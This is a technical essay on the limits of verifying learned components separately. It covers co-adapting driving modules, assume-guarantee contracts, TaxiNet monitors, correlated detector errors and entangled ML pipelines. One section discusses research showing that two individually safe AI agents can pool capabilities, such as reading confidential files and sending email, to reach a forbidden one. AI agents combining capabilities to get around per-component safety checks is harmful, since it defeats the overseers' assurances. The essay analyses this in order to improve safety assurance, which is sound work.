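# Co-adapting learned components and the limits of component-level safety assurance

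## What it means to verify a component, and what it means for components to co-adapt

Many AI systems are built from learned modules, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data, and some modules take the outputs of others as inputs. Component-level assurance means gathering evidence that one module meets a safety requirement while the rest of the system is held fixed or represented by assumptions. But modules rarely stay unchanged after testing. Developers retrain them, often on data that other modules produced, and some modules keep adjusting in use. Modules co-adapt when two or more of them change in response to each other's outputs. It is then an open question how far the evidence for each module still supports a claim about the whole system.

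A self-driving car is the usual example. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Winter, Vivekanandan et al., 2025) divides the typical driving stack into perception, prediction and planning. In a simple stack, a camera supplies images, a detector marks the cars and pedestrians in them, a trajectory predictor estimates where each will be a few seconds later, and a planner chooses the car's own path. Suppose each part has passed its test. The detector found almost every pedestrian in a large set of labelled photographs. The predictor forecast movements closely when given exact past positions, and the planner kept its distance from other cars and pedestrians when given good forecasts. These results don't establish whether the car is safe, because no test gave the predictor the jittery, incomplete positions that this detector reports, or gave the planner this predictor's mistaken forecasts.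 Next month the detector team may also release a new version with a better score and a different pattern of errors.

Systems built around language models have the same structure. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines a compound AI system as one that tackles a task with multiple interacting components, such as a search module that fetches documents and a language model that writes an answer from them. Another survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), describes such systems as assemblies of independently pretrained modules with no shared training objective.

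### What passes between modules

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper on aircraft systems, defines a learned model as a mapping f: X → Y that a learning algorithm constructs from examples, where X is the space of inputs and Y the space of outputs. It uses "component" to mean one or more models together with the hardware they run on and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The boundary of a component is partly a matter of choice. *AI Safety* (2026) treats it as relative, since a model together with its monitors and surrounding software can, once assured, become a single component of a larger system.

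The interface is whatever passes from one module to the next, along with the rules about its form. It may be a list of labelled objects, each with a bounding box. It may also include scores. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes an image-captioning system whose detector turns an image into pairs of an object name and a confidence score. Or the interface may be a vector, a long row of numbers that no person chose or labelled, taken from inside a neural network.

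Checking the form of a message catches few problems. If a retrained detector gives 0.9 to objects that its predecessor scored at 0.7, every message still has the right type, but a planner that ignores anything under 0.8 will no longer ignore those objects. Changes are even harder to catch when the message is a learned vector. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write a driving stack as two functions, z = p(o) for perception and a = π(z) for the driving policy, where o is the observation, z the vector and a the action. If a second perception network is trained with the same kind of labels and the same vector length, the old π may still be unable to use its z for the same street scene, because nothing in the training ties a given position in the vector to a given meaning. Winter and colleagues note that engineered interfaces such as boxes are easier to explain and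 to check by rule. Learned interfaces typically perform better but are more vulnerable when the surroundings change.

A learned module, whatever its interface, lacks a full written statement of which outputs are right for which inputs. Kästner and colleagues contrast this with tax software, in which one component computes income, another computes deductions, and a third prints the return. An accountant can say whether each component's output is correct given its input. Developers can therefore trace an error to a component, and repairing one component should never make the returns less correct. Nobody can specify the correct outputs of a pedestrian detector in this way. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write the rule down, and they expect any model they train to give some wrong answers. (Ordinary software seldom has complete specifications either, but its programmers could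 in principle write one if asked.) The lack of a specification also affects whoever designs the next module in the system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that YOLO, a widely used object detector, and LaneNet, which finds lane markings, come without any specification of their errors.

### What the evidence holds fixed

Engineers have measurements instead of a specification. The most common is a score on a fixed dataset, such as the share of pedestrians that the detector found. The score applies only to one version of the module and one source of data. Vision benchmarks draw their test images from the same distribution as the training images, or are at least assumed to, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). Distribution shift is a difference between the data a module was trained or tested on and the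 data it receives in use. Fog or a neighbouring module can cause it. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) observes that benchmarks for trajectory prediction typically feed the predictor curated perception results. The predictor's input distribution therefore shifts when engineers first connect it to a real detector, and again each time the detector changes.

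A proof about a network covers every input within stated bounds, including inputs that nobody has tried. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest for verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a pre-condition that bounds the inputs, a post-condition on the outputs, and a time limit. The tool must either prove that every input within the bounds satisfies the post-condition or produce a counterexample. One benchmark uses networks that sort German road signs into 43 classes. Each of its problems starts with a photograph and lets every pixel vary by up to a set amount, and the tool must determine whether the network's classification can change. The benchmark has 45 problems, made from three photographs for each of three networks at five sizes of variation.

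Such a proof is exact, but it covers only one network with frozen weights and inputs close to one picture. Stacks of networks fit the format awkwardly. Another benchmark in the same contest started from a database index made of several networks in a tree, where the first network's prediction selects which one runs next. That switch was inconvenient or impossible for the tools to handle, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The specification language that the organisers introduced in 2026 does allow a problem to refer to several networks.

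Statistical error bounds give up certainty and cover ordinary operation instead. Pai works through a case in which an aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign. A network examines twelve successive images, and the system confirms the sign if at least six of them yield a detection. The safety assessment tolerates a failure to confirm in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. Suppose the network misses the sign in a fraction p of images, independently from one image to the next. Then the chance of failure is the chance of seven or more misses in twelve:

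Pr(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, with i running from 7 to 12.

This meets the target as long as p stays below about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, then asks how many test images are needed to establish it. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average over n independent samples is likely to stray from the true value, gives n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the tolerated error in the estimate and δ is the probability of exceeding it. With ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, at least 26,393 images are needed.

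That number is meaningful only under several assumptions. Pai assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data, pre-processing that adds nothing misleading, and no other object that could be mistaken for the sign. The test samples must also be independent, and the input distribution must stay stable for as long as anyone relies on the bound. Pai acknowledges that successive video frames are not independent, so the paper uses the twelve-image formula to set requirements, not to verify them. At p = 0.1, the formula gives about one failure in 20,000 operations, but the rate would be one in ten if the twelve frames were so alike that the network missed either all of them or none.

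Some methods use a bound of this kind in a larger analysis. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes approaches that estimate from data how wrong the perception module can be, then combine that estimate with the known equations of the vehicle's motion to compute which states the vehicle can reach. The bound replaces the perception module in the analysis, so engineers have to estimate it again when the module changes.

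Planners raise a further difficulty because their outputs affect their later inputs. An open-loop test compares the planner's proposals with what an expert driver did in a recording, which stays the same whatever the planner proposes. A closed-loop test carries out the proposals, in a simulator or on a road, so the planner has to respond to their consequences. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a learned driving policy that strays slightly from the expert's line reaches situations that were rare in its training data, makes larger errors there, and strays further. An open-loop test cannot show this distribution shift because the policy's own actions cause it.

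### Why engineers assure the parts separately

People who build such systems already know this. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) reports that under AMLAS, a published method for building safety arguments about learned components, these arguments are meaningful only in the context of the wider system. Engineers still work component by component, and they have decent reasons for doing so.

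In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a way to estimate a component's reliability from field data, separately for each kind of situation, such as rain at night. They assess components separately because they consider a single statistical model of a whole driving system infeasible and prone to error. They say that industry currently neither has nor demands complete statistical evidence for an entire system, and instead combines numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. They leave combining the estimates for several components to future work.

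The number of components also matters. Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, contained 18 learned models in the version that Kästner and colleagues cite, which makes 153 pairs, not counting interactions among three or more. A team can understand one module, improve it, and reuse it elsewhere. The parts also often come from different firms. Telephone networks in the 1990s, for example, combined features from many providers and equipment makers, and none of them could foresee every combination.

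Modules also differ in how often they can be updated. Li and colleagues write that perception modules change often because of retraining, new sensors or larger datasets. Driving policies are harder to update, since useful feedback is sparse and mistakes are dangerous. If a company had to retrain and revalidate the policy for each new detector, it could update the other modules only as often as the slowest one.

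The drawbacks of modularity appear at the interfaces between modules. Guan and colleagues point out that a detector team may improve a metric that is only weakly related to planning, and that a predictor may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. These problems are a large part of the case for training modules together.

### Three ways for modules to adapt to each other

Joint training adjusts several modules at once. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes UniAD, a 2023 driving system whose perception and prediction modules pass internal query vectors to one another and on to a planner. Its developers optimised the chain for the final plan. The detector's parameters adjust to help the planner, and the planner's parameters adjust to that detector's particular errors. This adaptation stops when training stops, so engineers can then test the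 finished modules together. But a test of the detector alone measures something that training did not quite optimise for.

Components can also co-adapt when they are retrained separately, though this happens more slowly and leaves fewer traces. Labelling trajectories by hand is expensive, so most motion forecasting datasets used the output of the recording car's own perception system as ground truth, according to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021). That paper introduced a dataset labelled by a more accurate offline system, which was also built on an object detector. *PPT* (2024) pretrains predictors on trajectories that existing detectors and trackers generate. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) gives a sound reason for training on a tracker's output, which is that the predictor will receive exactly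 this kind of output in use.

In all of these cases, perception influences prediction but not the reverse, so the two are not yet co-adapting. But suppose the perception team uses the predictor's forecasts to fill in labels for pedestrians who disappear behind a parked van. The next detector then learns partly from the predictor, which learned from the previous detector. If nobody recorded where those labels came from, the two teams have created a hidden feedback loop, in which a model's outputs become later training data without a record.

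Components can adapt during use without a new release. Pai calls a model static if it does not continue to learn in use, so that the same input always produces the same output. A detector with test-time updates is not static. It might re-estimate some internal settings from the last few hundred images, so that an hour of fog changes the network itself. If the predictor that uses its output keeps a running estimate of the detector's errors, the two are adjusting to each other on the road, in a combination that no test has covered. Language-model agents can adapt to each other in a similar way even when their weights are frozen. One agent leaves a note in a shared memory, a second reads it, acts on it and leaves its own note, and the accumulated text changes what both do the next day.

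### Fixed parts that interact badly

Many systems fail because of how their components interact, even when no component learns. The standard example in software engineering, which Kästner and colleagues retell, is a telephone line with both call forwarding and call waiting. Each feature works by itself, but when a call arrives on a busy line, both try to handle it. They also describe two blog plugins, one that replaces a weather tag ending in a colon and a square bracket, and another that turns that pair of characters into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather tag, even though neither plugin has changed and each does what its author intended.

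To separate failures of composition from failures of adaptation, we can imagine freezing every module at the version that passed its own test, connecting them, and running the system in the conditions where it failed. If it still fails, the fault lies in the composition, and a sufficiently thorough test of the assembled system could have found it before release. If it fails only with the later versions, which changed in response to one another, the same test would have passed, but its result would have gone out of date. In an intermediate case, the system fails because one module changed while its neighbour stayed the same, so there was no mutual adjustment. This failure comes from entanglement, a dependence between learned modules in which altering one affects how well another works.

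Engineers can guard against bad combinations of fixed parts by testing the assembly or by writing contracts, which pair what a module assumes about its inputs with what it guarantees about its outputs. A contract can also survive an update, but only if the new version still keeps the guarantee its neighbours' assumptions depend on. For a learned module, someone has to establish this again after each update.

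## When component guarantees add up to a system guarantee

Contracts fit together most easily in a one-way chain. Suppose a detector guarantees that in daylight every position it reports is within half a metre of the truth, and a planner guarantees to keep clear of pedestrians as long as the positions it receives are that accurate. The detector's guarantee implies the planner's assumption, so engineers can conclude without testing the two together that the pair keeps clear of pedestrians in daylight. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. The pattern is attractive for systems with learned parts because building and verifying one faithful model of the complete system is generally intractable, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

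The same paper adds the condition that the interface must preserve the meaning of whatever the contracts mention. If the detector measures distances from the front bumper and the planner treats them as distances from the rear axle, each module can satisfy its contract as written while every distance the planner uses is wrong by several metres. When the interface is an unlabelled learned vector, even writing the contract is hard.

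### Guarantees that depend on each other

A driving stack is a loop, because steering affects where the car goes and therefore what its camera sees next. Suppose a lane detector locates the car to within 20 centimetres as long as the car is less than a metre from the centre of its lane, where its training pictures were taken. The controller keeps the car less than a metre from the centre as long as the detector's estimates are accurate to within 20 centimetres, so each module's guarantee depends on the other's.

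*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) gives the general form of the argument, which computer scientists call assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers verify that component A guarantees p if its environment provides q, and separately that component B guarantees q if its environment provides p. They then connect A and B, so that each becomes the other's environment, and conclude that the pair guarantees both p and q. Logically, this conclusion does not follow, just as two guests who each promise to come to a party if the other comes can both stay home without breaking their promises.

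In 1993 Abadi and Lamport, in *Composing Specifications*, worked out when the conclusion is nevertheless sound. Their Composition Principle has three conditions:

1. The components' guarantees together imply the guarantee wanted of the system.
2. Those guarantees, plus whatever the outside world provides, imply every component's assumption.
3. Each component keeps its guarantee when its own assumption holds.

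They then use two boxes, wired to each other, to show that these conditions are not always enough. Box 1 guarantees never to send a "1" if it never receives a "2", and Box 2 guarantees never to send a "2" if it never receives a "1". When connected, the boxes never send either, as the principle predicts. The principle fails when "eventually" replaces "never". Box 1 then guarantees that it will eventually send a "1" if it eventually receives a "2", and Box 2 guarantees the reverse. The principle predicts that the connected boxes will eventually send both signals, but if each box waits for the other's signal before sending its own, both meet their specifications and neither ever sends anything.

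The "never" statements are safety properties, meaning that something bad does not happen. The "eventually" statements are liveness properties, meaning that something good happens at some time. A component breaks a safety property at a definite moment, which allows an induction over time. The car starts in the middle of its lane. If neither module has broken its guarantee up to some step, then both assumptions have held up to that step, so neither module breaks its guarantee at the next one. This induction doesn't work for a liveness property, which has no first moment of failure, since a box that has not sent its signal yet may still send it. Two cars at a junction, each certain to go once the other has gone, are in the same position as the waiting boxes.

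Abadi and Lamport revised the timing in this induction. In 1993 they wrote a contract as "the assumption implies the guarantee", which also accepts a component that breaks its guarantee before its surroundings break the assumption. For example, a planner that hit a cyclist on Monday would satisfy its contract if the detector failed on Tuesday. *Conjoining Specifications*, published two years later, instead requires the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. The 1993 theorem requires the assumptions to be safety properties but allows the guarantees to include liveness. Adding a deadline to a promise often makes it usable as an assumption. A module can safely assume that its neighbour will stop the car within ten seconds of a fault, because a breach would occur at a definite time, but it can't safely assume that the neighbour will stop the car eventually.

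None of this depends on which components are installed, so engineers can swap a component for any other that meets the same contract. But the theory defines a property as a set of behaviours, and each run of the system satisfies or violates it independently of other runs. Abadi and Lamport point out that such a property can limit the average response time within one run, but not the average over all possible runs. A detector's miss rate is an average over possible runs. Most teams' evidence about a learned module is of this kind, so this theorem cannot combine it into a system guarantee.

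### A proof that outlasts the network

Small controllers can meet the stricter standard. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) prove that a car steered by a neural network on a straight road in a crosswind never leaves the road, however long it drives. They assume that the wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step and that the position sensor errs by at most 0.25 units.

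The proof has two halves. One half establishes that the network N satisfies a contract ψ. The other establishes that every function f that satisfies ψ keeps the car on the road:

ψ(N) and, for all f, ψ(f) ⇒ the system containing f is safe.

In the example, ψ requires that |c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 whenever |x₀| and |x₁| are both at most 3.25. Here x₀ is the latest sensor reading, x₁ is the previous one, and c is the network's change to the car's sideways velocity. The car's next position would be 2x₀ − x₁ if it carried on as before, so the network has to offset that value to within 1.25 units.

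A short calculation shows that this is enough. The next true position differs from c + 2x₀ − x₁ by the new gust, at most 1, and by the errors in the two readings, at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. It is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 units from the centre. The next reading is then less than 3.25, which is inside the range the contract covers, so the argument repeats at the following step, as in the earlier induction over time.

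If the developers retrain the network, they must prove ψ for the new version with an automatic solver, but the half of the proof about the road, the wind and the car still holds. If they replace the sensor with a learned one, they have nothing to redo as long as its errors stay within 0.25, even if the errors follow a very different pattern. If its errors reach 0.3, the same sum gives 3.15 and the proof no longer holds. A guarantee for every input in a declared range survives any upstream change that keeps the inputs in that range.

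The network here receives two numbers, and the proof assumes the model of wind and motion is correct. Nobody knows how to specify a comparable range of inputs for street scenes, where it would have to cover every picture a camera might take of a pedestrian.

### Why regulators certified whole aircraft

In *Modular Certification* (2001), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, asked why regulators certified an aircraft only as a whole, with no established way to approve a piece of software separately and reuse the approval. His answer was that an interface describes normal operation, whereas certification is largely about what happens when things break. His example is Concorde's tyres. Their normal interfaces with the aircraft are mechanical, where the wheels meet the runway, and thermal, since hot tyres give off heat after the undercarriage retracts. But a disintegrating tyre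 can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. A list of normal interfaces would not include this hazard, which might not exist on an aircraft of another shape.

Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, and proposes a narrower version for software. Each component's contract must include what the component does after it has failed, and what it can still guarantee after its neighbours have failed. He arranges these guarantees in levels, with normal operation at level 0. If a component's internal faults are no worse than level i, and all its neighbours deliver level i or better, it must also deliver level i or better. Without such a rule, there could be what he calls a domino effect, in which one component's failure lowers its neighbour's guarantee, which lowers the first component's guarantee further, and so on.

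The scheme also needs partitioning, an architecture that prevents a faulty program from overwriting another program's memory or blocking its messages. The hardware and operating system have to enforce this, because a faulty program cannot be relied on to do so.

Partitioned components can still affect each other through the equipment they control. In the 2003 talk *Modular Certification Research Activities*, Rushby gives the example of the controllers for an engine and its thrust reverser, the doors that redirect thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. The doors must not move while thrust is above idle. The two controllers can affect each other through the engine, whether or not they exchange messages. Rushby sees no way to avoid looking for such hazards in the system as a whole. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby notes that assume-guarantee reasoning assumes programs interact only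 through explicit computational mechanisms, such as shared variables.

Learned driving modules are coupled through the car in the same way. A retrained planner that brakes harder will tilt the camera towards the road more often, which changes the detector's images even though the planner sends the detector no data. Modules can also affect each other through training data, which avionics engineers did not have to consider. Partitioning prevents one program from accessing another's memory, but one team's outputs can still end up in another team's training set.

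The levels are also harder to apply to learned modules. In his 2011 paper, Rushby notes that systems with many layers of redundancy often cope very well with a subsystem that fails cleanly, but less well with one that misbehaves. Neural networks seldom fail cleanly. For example, a network that misses a pedestrian usually outputs a correctly formatted result that shows an empty road.

### Working out what a network must guarantee

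Someone also has to devise the right contracts. Rushby writes that if two teams develop components without knowledge of each other, it takes luck or unusual foresight for the assumptions and guarantees to match. One remedy is to calculate a component's weakest assumption, which excludes only what the component cannot tolerate.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, a 24-layer perception network in an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a picture of the taxiway, and a controller then orders a left turn, a right turn or neither. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

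They first removed the camera and the network, leaving the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion, which they made finite by dividing distances and headings into bands. They let the missing network's estimates take any value, however absurd. An algorithm marks every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, then works backwards to find and forbid the estimates that would lead there. The behaviour still allowed is the weakest assumption, and the system is safe if and only if the camera and network together satisfy it.

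This assumption tolerates many mistakes. Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the line and has turned right by more than 11.66 degrees. The network may report both position and heading correctly, or it may wrongly report that the aircraft is near the line or that it is pointing straight ahead, but not both. In all three permitted cases the controller correctly turns left, although an accuracy score would count two of them as errors.

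The true position of a moving aircraft is unknown, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed a stricter assumption that refers only to the estimates. This assumption is much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With three bands for distance and three for heading, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 101 bands for distance, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709, and the computation took 82 seconds on a laptop.

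A system guarantee would still require a proof that the network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model every image that the camera might deliver. They propose using the assumption as a monitor that checks the estimates during operation and aborts, stopping the aircraft, when they violate it. The monitor guarantees safety in the model. However, using error rates measured on 11,108 images, they calculated that the probability of an abort tends to 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

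The method handles changes to the network more easily than changes to the controller. The team can retrain the network as often as it likes and judge each version against the same assumption, because the calculation used the controller but not the network. If another team meanwhile retunes the controller to suit the current network's behavior, the assumption has to be recalculated, and a network that satisfied the old one may violate the new one.

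Later work on TaxiNet estimates how likely the aircraft is to fail, instead of requiring certainty that it won't. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the images into bright and dark. The network put the heading in the right band for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far during two consecutive 20-step periods, given at least a 90% chance that it starts on the centre line and pointing along it.

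| Light in the two periods | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 |

A single test set would have given the pooled figure, which is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The network and the controller were the same in every row. The contrast is too large to dismiss, even though Watson and colleagues warn that their model is a high-level abstraction and that readers should treat the probabilities with caution.

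They also give a rule for joining periods whose order nobody knows in advance. If each period starts from a suitable condition, restores that condition for the next, and has an error probability of at most ε, then k periods have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light, they found a condition that works with ε = 0.01. The bound rises to about 0.39 after 50 bright periods, so the guarantee can be poor over a working day even though it is good for a single period.

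### Guarantees that hold on average

The crosswind contract covers every pair of readings in its range, so it does not matter how often each pair occurs. The TaxiNet percentages are frequencies for one mixture of images. Simple arithmetic gives how quickly such a guarantee weakens when the mixture changes.

Suppose a predictor makes a dangerous forecast for 1% of the inputs it receives from the current detector. The detector team releases an update, and the predictor stays the same. The total variation distance d between the old and new input distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. A dangerous forecast is such an event, so its new probability is at most 1% + d. If d = 0.05, the guarantee weakens from 1% to 6%. The rate of dangerous forecasts reaches 6% if the update moves 5% of the probability from inputs that the predictor handled well to inputs for which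 it makes dangerous forecasts. These distances can add up, so five such updates in a row could raise the bound to 26%, even if each one looks small.

The inequality also gives a minimum distance between two kinds of image from the difference in their error rates. TaxiNet's heading errors rose from 8.75% on bright images to 46.13% on dark ones, so the distance between the two kinds is at least 0.37.

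Measuring d directly is much harder, at least for images. A new camera that makes every pixel slightly brighter might never produce a picture that the old camera could have produced. Then d = 1 and the bound is 100%, even if the network's answers don't change. The bound is more useful for a narrow interface, such as a short list of positions, where a team can collect enough examples to compare the two distributions.

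Probabilistic contracts can also mislead anyone who tracks their scores across updates. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, counts a run as satisfying a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. This follows the logic of "if", but it means that a score can rise because the assumption fails more often. Suppose a planner's assumption holds in every run and its guarantee holds in 99% of them, for a score of 99%. A detector update then breaks the assumption in a fifth of the runs, and the planner still meets its guarantee in 99% of the rest. The score rises to 99.2%, even though the contract no longer guarantees anything in a fifth of the runs.

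Probabilistic contracts compose if their failure rates are measured over the same distribution of runs. If the detector breaks its guarantee in at most 1% of runs and the planner breaks its contract in at most 1%, the pair fails in at most 2%. In practice, both rates must come from runs of the assembled system with its current modules, which removes much of the convenience of testing the parts separately.

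When the environment changes, a team can at least estimate how far the old guarantee still applies. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that no one had examined earlier guarantees of this type, including those that bound a vision module's error, under a change in the visual distribution. They record how often a vision module makes each kind of error and put an interval around each frequency. Then they compute the highest probability of failure, β, that frequencies inside those intervals allow. For a new environment, they gather fresh runs and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that its frequencies lie inside the old intervals. This gives a nested guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. As conditions drift, the team can see the confidence fall gradually.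 The team could presumably repeat the procedure for an updated vision module, but would need new runs each time.

### Two detectors that miss the same pedestrian

Engineers often try to make up for an imperfect module by adding a second one. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either reports one. If their misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or 0.01%. If they miss the same pedestrians, the joint miss rate is still 1%, so the second detector adds nothing. In general, the joint rate is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each detector's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of only 0.1 gives a joint rate of about 0.11%, about eleven times the rate under independence.

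Testing each detector separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each scores 99% in all of them. Shared training can correlate the detectors' errors. If one team labelled the data for both and overlooked people in wheelchairs, or if one detector's outputs served as labels for the other, both will tend to have the same blind spots. Retraining them on each other's labels could raise the correlation while both scores stay at 99%.

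Only a large joint test can show whether the joint miss rate is below 0.01%. To show this with 95% confidence, a team would need to test about 30,000 independent pedestrians without a single joint miss.

Conventional software has failed in this way too. The first Ariane 5 rocket, Flight 501, carried two inertial reference systems reused from Ariane 4, where they had worked well. Rushby recounts in his 2003 talk that the new rocket's greater horizontal velocity caused an arithmetic overflow in one unit. The flight control system switched to the other, which had already failed for the same reason. The flight control system then interpreted the unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the booster nozzles to their limits, which destroyed the rocket. The designers had assumed that only random hardware faults could disable a unit, which made a double failure seem improbable.

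Rushby regards the accident as a failure to properly record two interface assumptions, one about the maximum horizontal velocity and the other about the independence of the two units. Neither unit had learned or changed since it passed its tests, but the rocket around them had changed.

### Two safe agents with an unsafe combination

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two AI agents can each be safe while their combined capabilities reach something forbidden, which appears to rule out component-level assurance altogether. In the paper, agents hold capabilities, such as access to a database or the ability to send messages, and rules determine which capabilities together produce further ones. An agent is safe if it cannot reach any forbidden capability by applying the rules repeatedly to what it holds.

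The proof is a single example with three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together produce f. One agent holds u₁ and the other holds u₂, so they can reach f only together. For instance, one agent might be able to read confidential files but not send anything, while the other can send e-mail but not read the files.

The theorem is correct, and the example is nearly as small as possible. Spera says the simplicity is intentional and acknowledges that logicians and computer scientists already knew of the phenomenon in other settings. Security researchers, for example, have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges that are harmless separately. Spera presents the contribution as a precise formulation of the phenomenon for AI agents and methods for finding the dangerous combinations.

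The paper concludes that an architecture that validates components individually and then composes them has no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully people design the components. This goes further than the proof, because the check that fails in the example covers only what an agent can do by itself and assumes nothing about the agent's surroundings. A contract for the first agent could state that it is safe provided that nothing connected to it supplies u₂. The second agent violates that assumption, so anyone who compared the contracts would refuse the connection. Spera's own remedy is similar in that it pools the capabilities of all the agents and applies the rules to the pool, which takes time linear in the size of the rule set. Writing the rules is harder in practice, since no calculation will find a dangerous combination that the rules omit.

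Spera also reports that 42.6% of real multi-tool trajectories contain conjunctive dependencies, which are steps that need two or more capabilities at once. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, finding the best price requires a traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search together. The figure comes from 900 recorded task sequences in two public benchmarks, ToolBench G3 (47.4%) and TaskBench DAG (36.5%). One team processed both benchmarks, partly with an automatic labelling rule, and replications on two further datasets were still pending. The figure makes it plausible that rules with several inputs are common in agent systems and that checking tools one at a time would overlook many combinations. It counts harmless and dangerous steps alike, so it does not measure how many of those combinations do harm.

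The theorem involves no adaptation. Both agents keep the capabilities they started with, and f is reachable as soon as somebody connects them, so freezing their versions would not prevent it. Spera extends the framework to rules that change over time and shows how to repeat the safety calculation after each addition. But somebody still adds each rule from outside, and neither agent changes in response to the other.

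## How changing one learned module damages another downstream

Because of entanglement, improving the detector can make the planner's results worse even in a one-way pipeline, where nothing the planner does affects the detector. Sometimes the results stay worse even after engineers retrain everything downstream.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues draw on Google's experience of maintaining learned systems to explain how modules become entangled. Their rule is "changing anything changes everything". A model with inputs x₁ to xₙ learns how much to rely on each input given the others, so if the distribution of x₁ changes, the right weights for all the other inputs can change too. They also apply the rule to training settings and data selection.

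Suppose a braking module combines two estimates of the distance to the car ahead, one from a camera model and one from a radar model. Both are typically wrong by 1 metre, and their errors are independent, so the best combination weights them equally. The camera team then halves its model's error. After the braking module is retrained, the best weights are 80% for the camera and 20% for the radar. The combined estimate is more accurate, but a camera fault now does more harm than it did in the old tests, and the radar provides less protection even though its model hasn't changed.

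### Models that depend on another model's mistakes

Teams often build this dependence deliberately. If a team has a model that estimates the walking speed of adults and needs the speed of children, the easiest solution is to train a small second model to correct the adult estimate. A third model may then correct the second for children on scooters. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. If the first model overestimates speeds by 0.3 metres per second, the later models learn to subtract that amount, and an update that removes the error leaves their estimates too low by the same amount. A long cascade can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single model more accurate makes the system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend adding inputs that let the original model distinguish the cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

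Other dependencies arise without the model's owners knowing. One team logs its model's predictions, and another team starts using them as an input. Sculley and colleagues call the second team's system an undeclared consumer. If the predictions were badly calibrated, so that a score of 0.9 meant a probability of 0.7, the consumer probably learned to treat 0.9 as 0.7. Correcting the calibration then breaks the consumer, and the first team has no reason to look for the damage. Access restrictions make such consumers visible. A team can also keep a frozen copy of the old signal for its consumers until they have checked the new one, although the copy grows stale and somebody has to maintain several versions. Undeclared consumers can also create hidden feedback loops if they affect later training data.

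All of this is testimony from experienced engineers, without measurements of how often it happens or how much harm it does.

### Better detections and worse captions

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) measured how improving one component affected an image-captioning system. The system's detector outputs words with confidence scores, a language model without access to the image turns those words into the 500 most likely captions, and a reranker uses the image to choose one. Building better components would have been slow, so the researchers paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output by hand. They then ran the remaining components on the corrected output and had workers rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

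One picture shows a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system's caption described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. When workers removed "computer" from the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, although the picture contains no person. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model rates a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the increase in the confidence for "glasses" from 0.63 to 1 in the corrected list also contributed.

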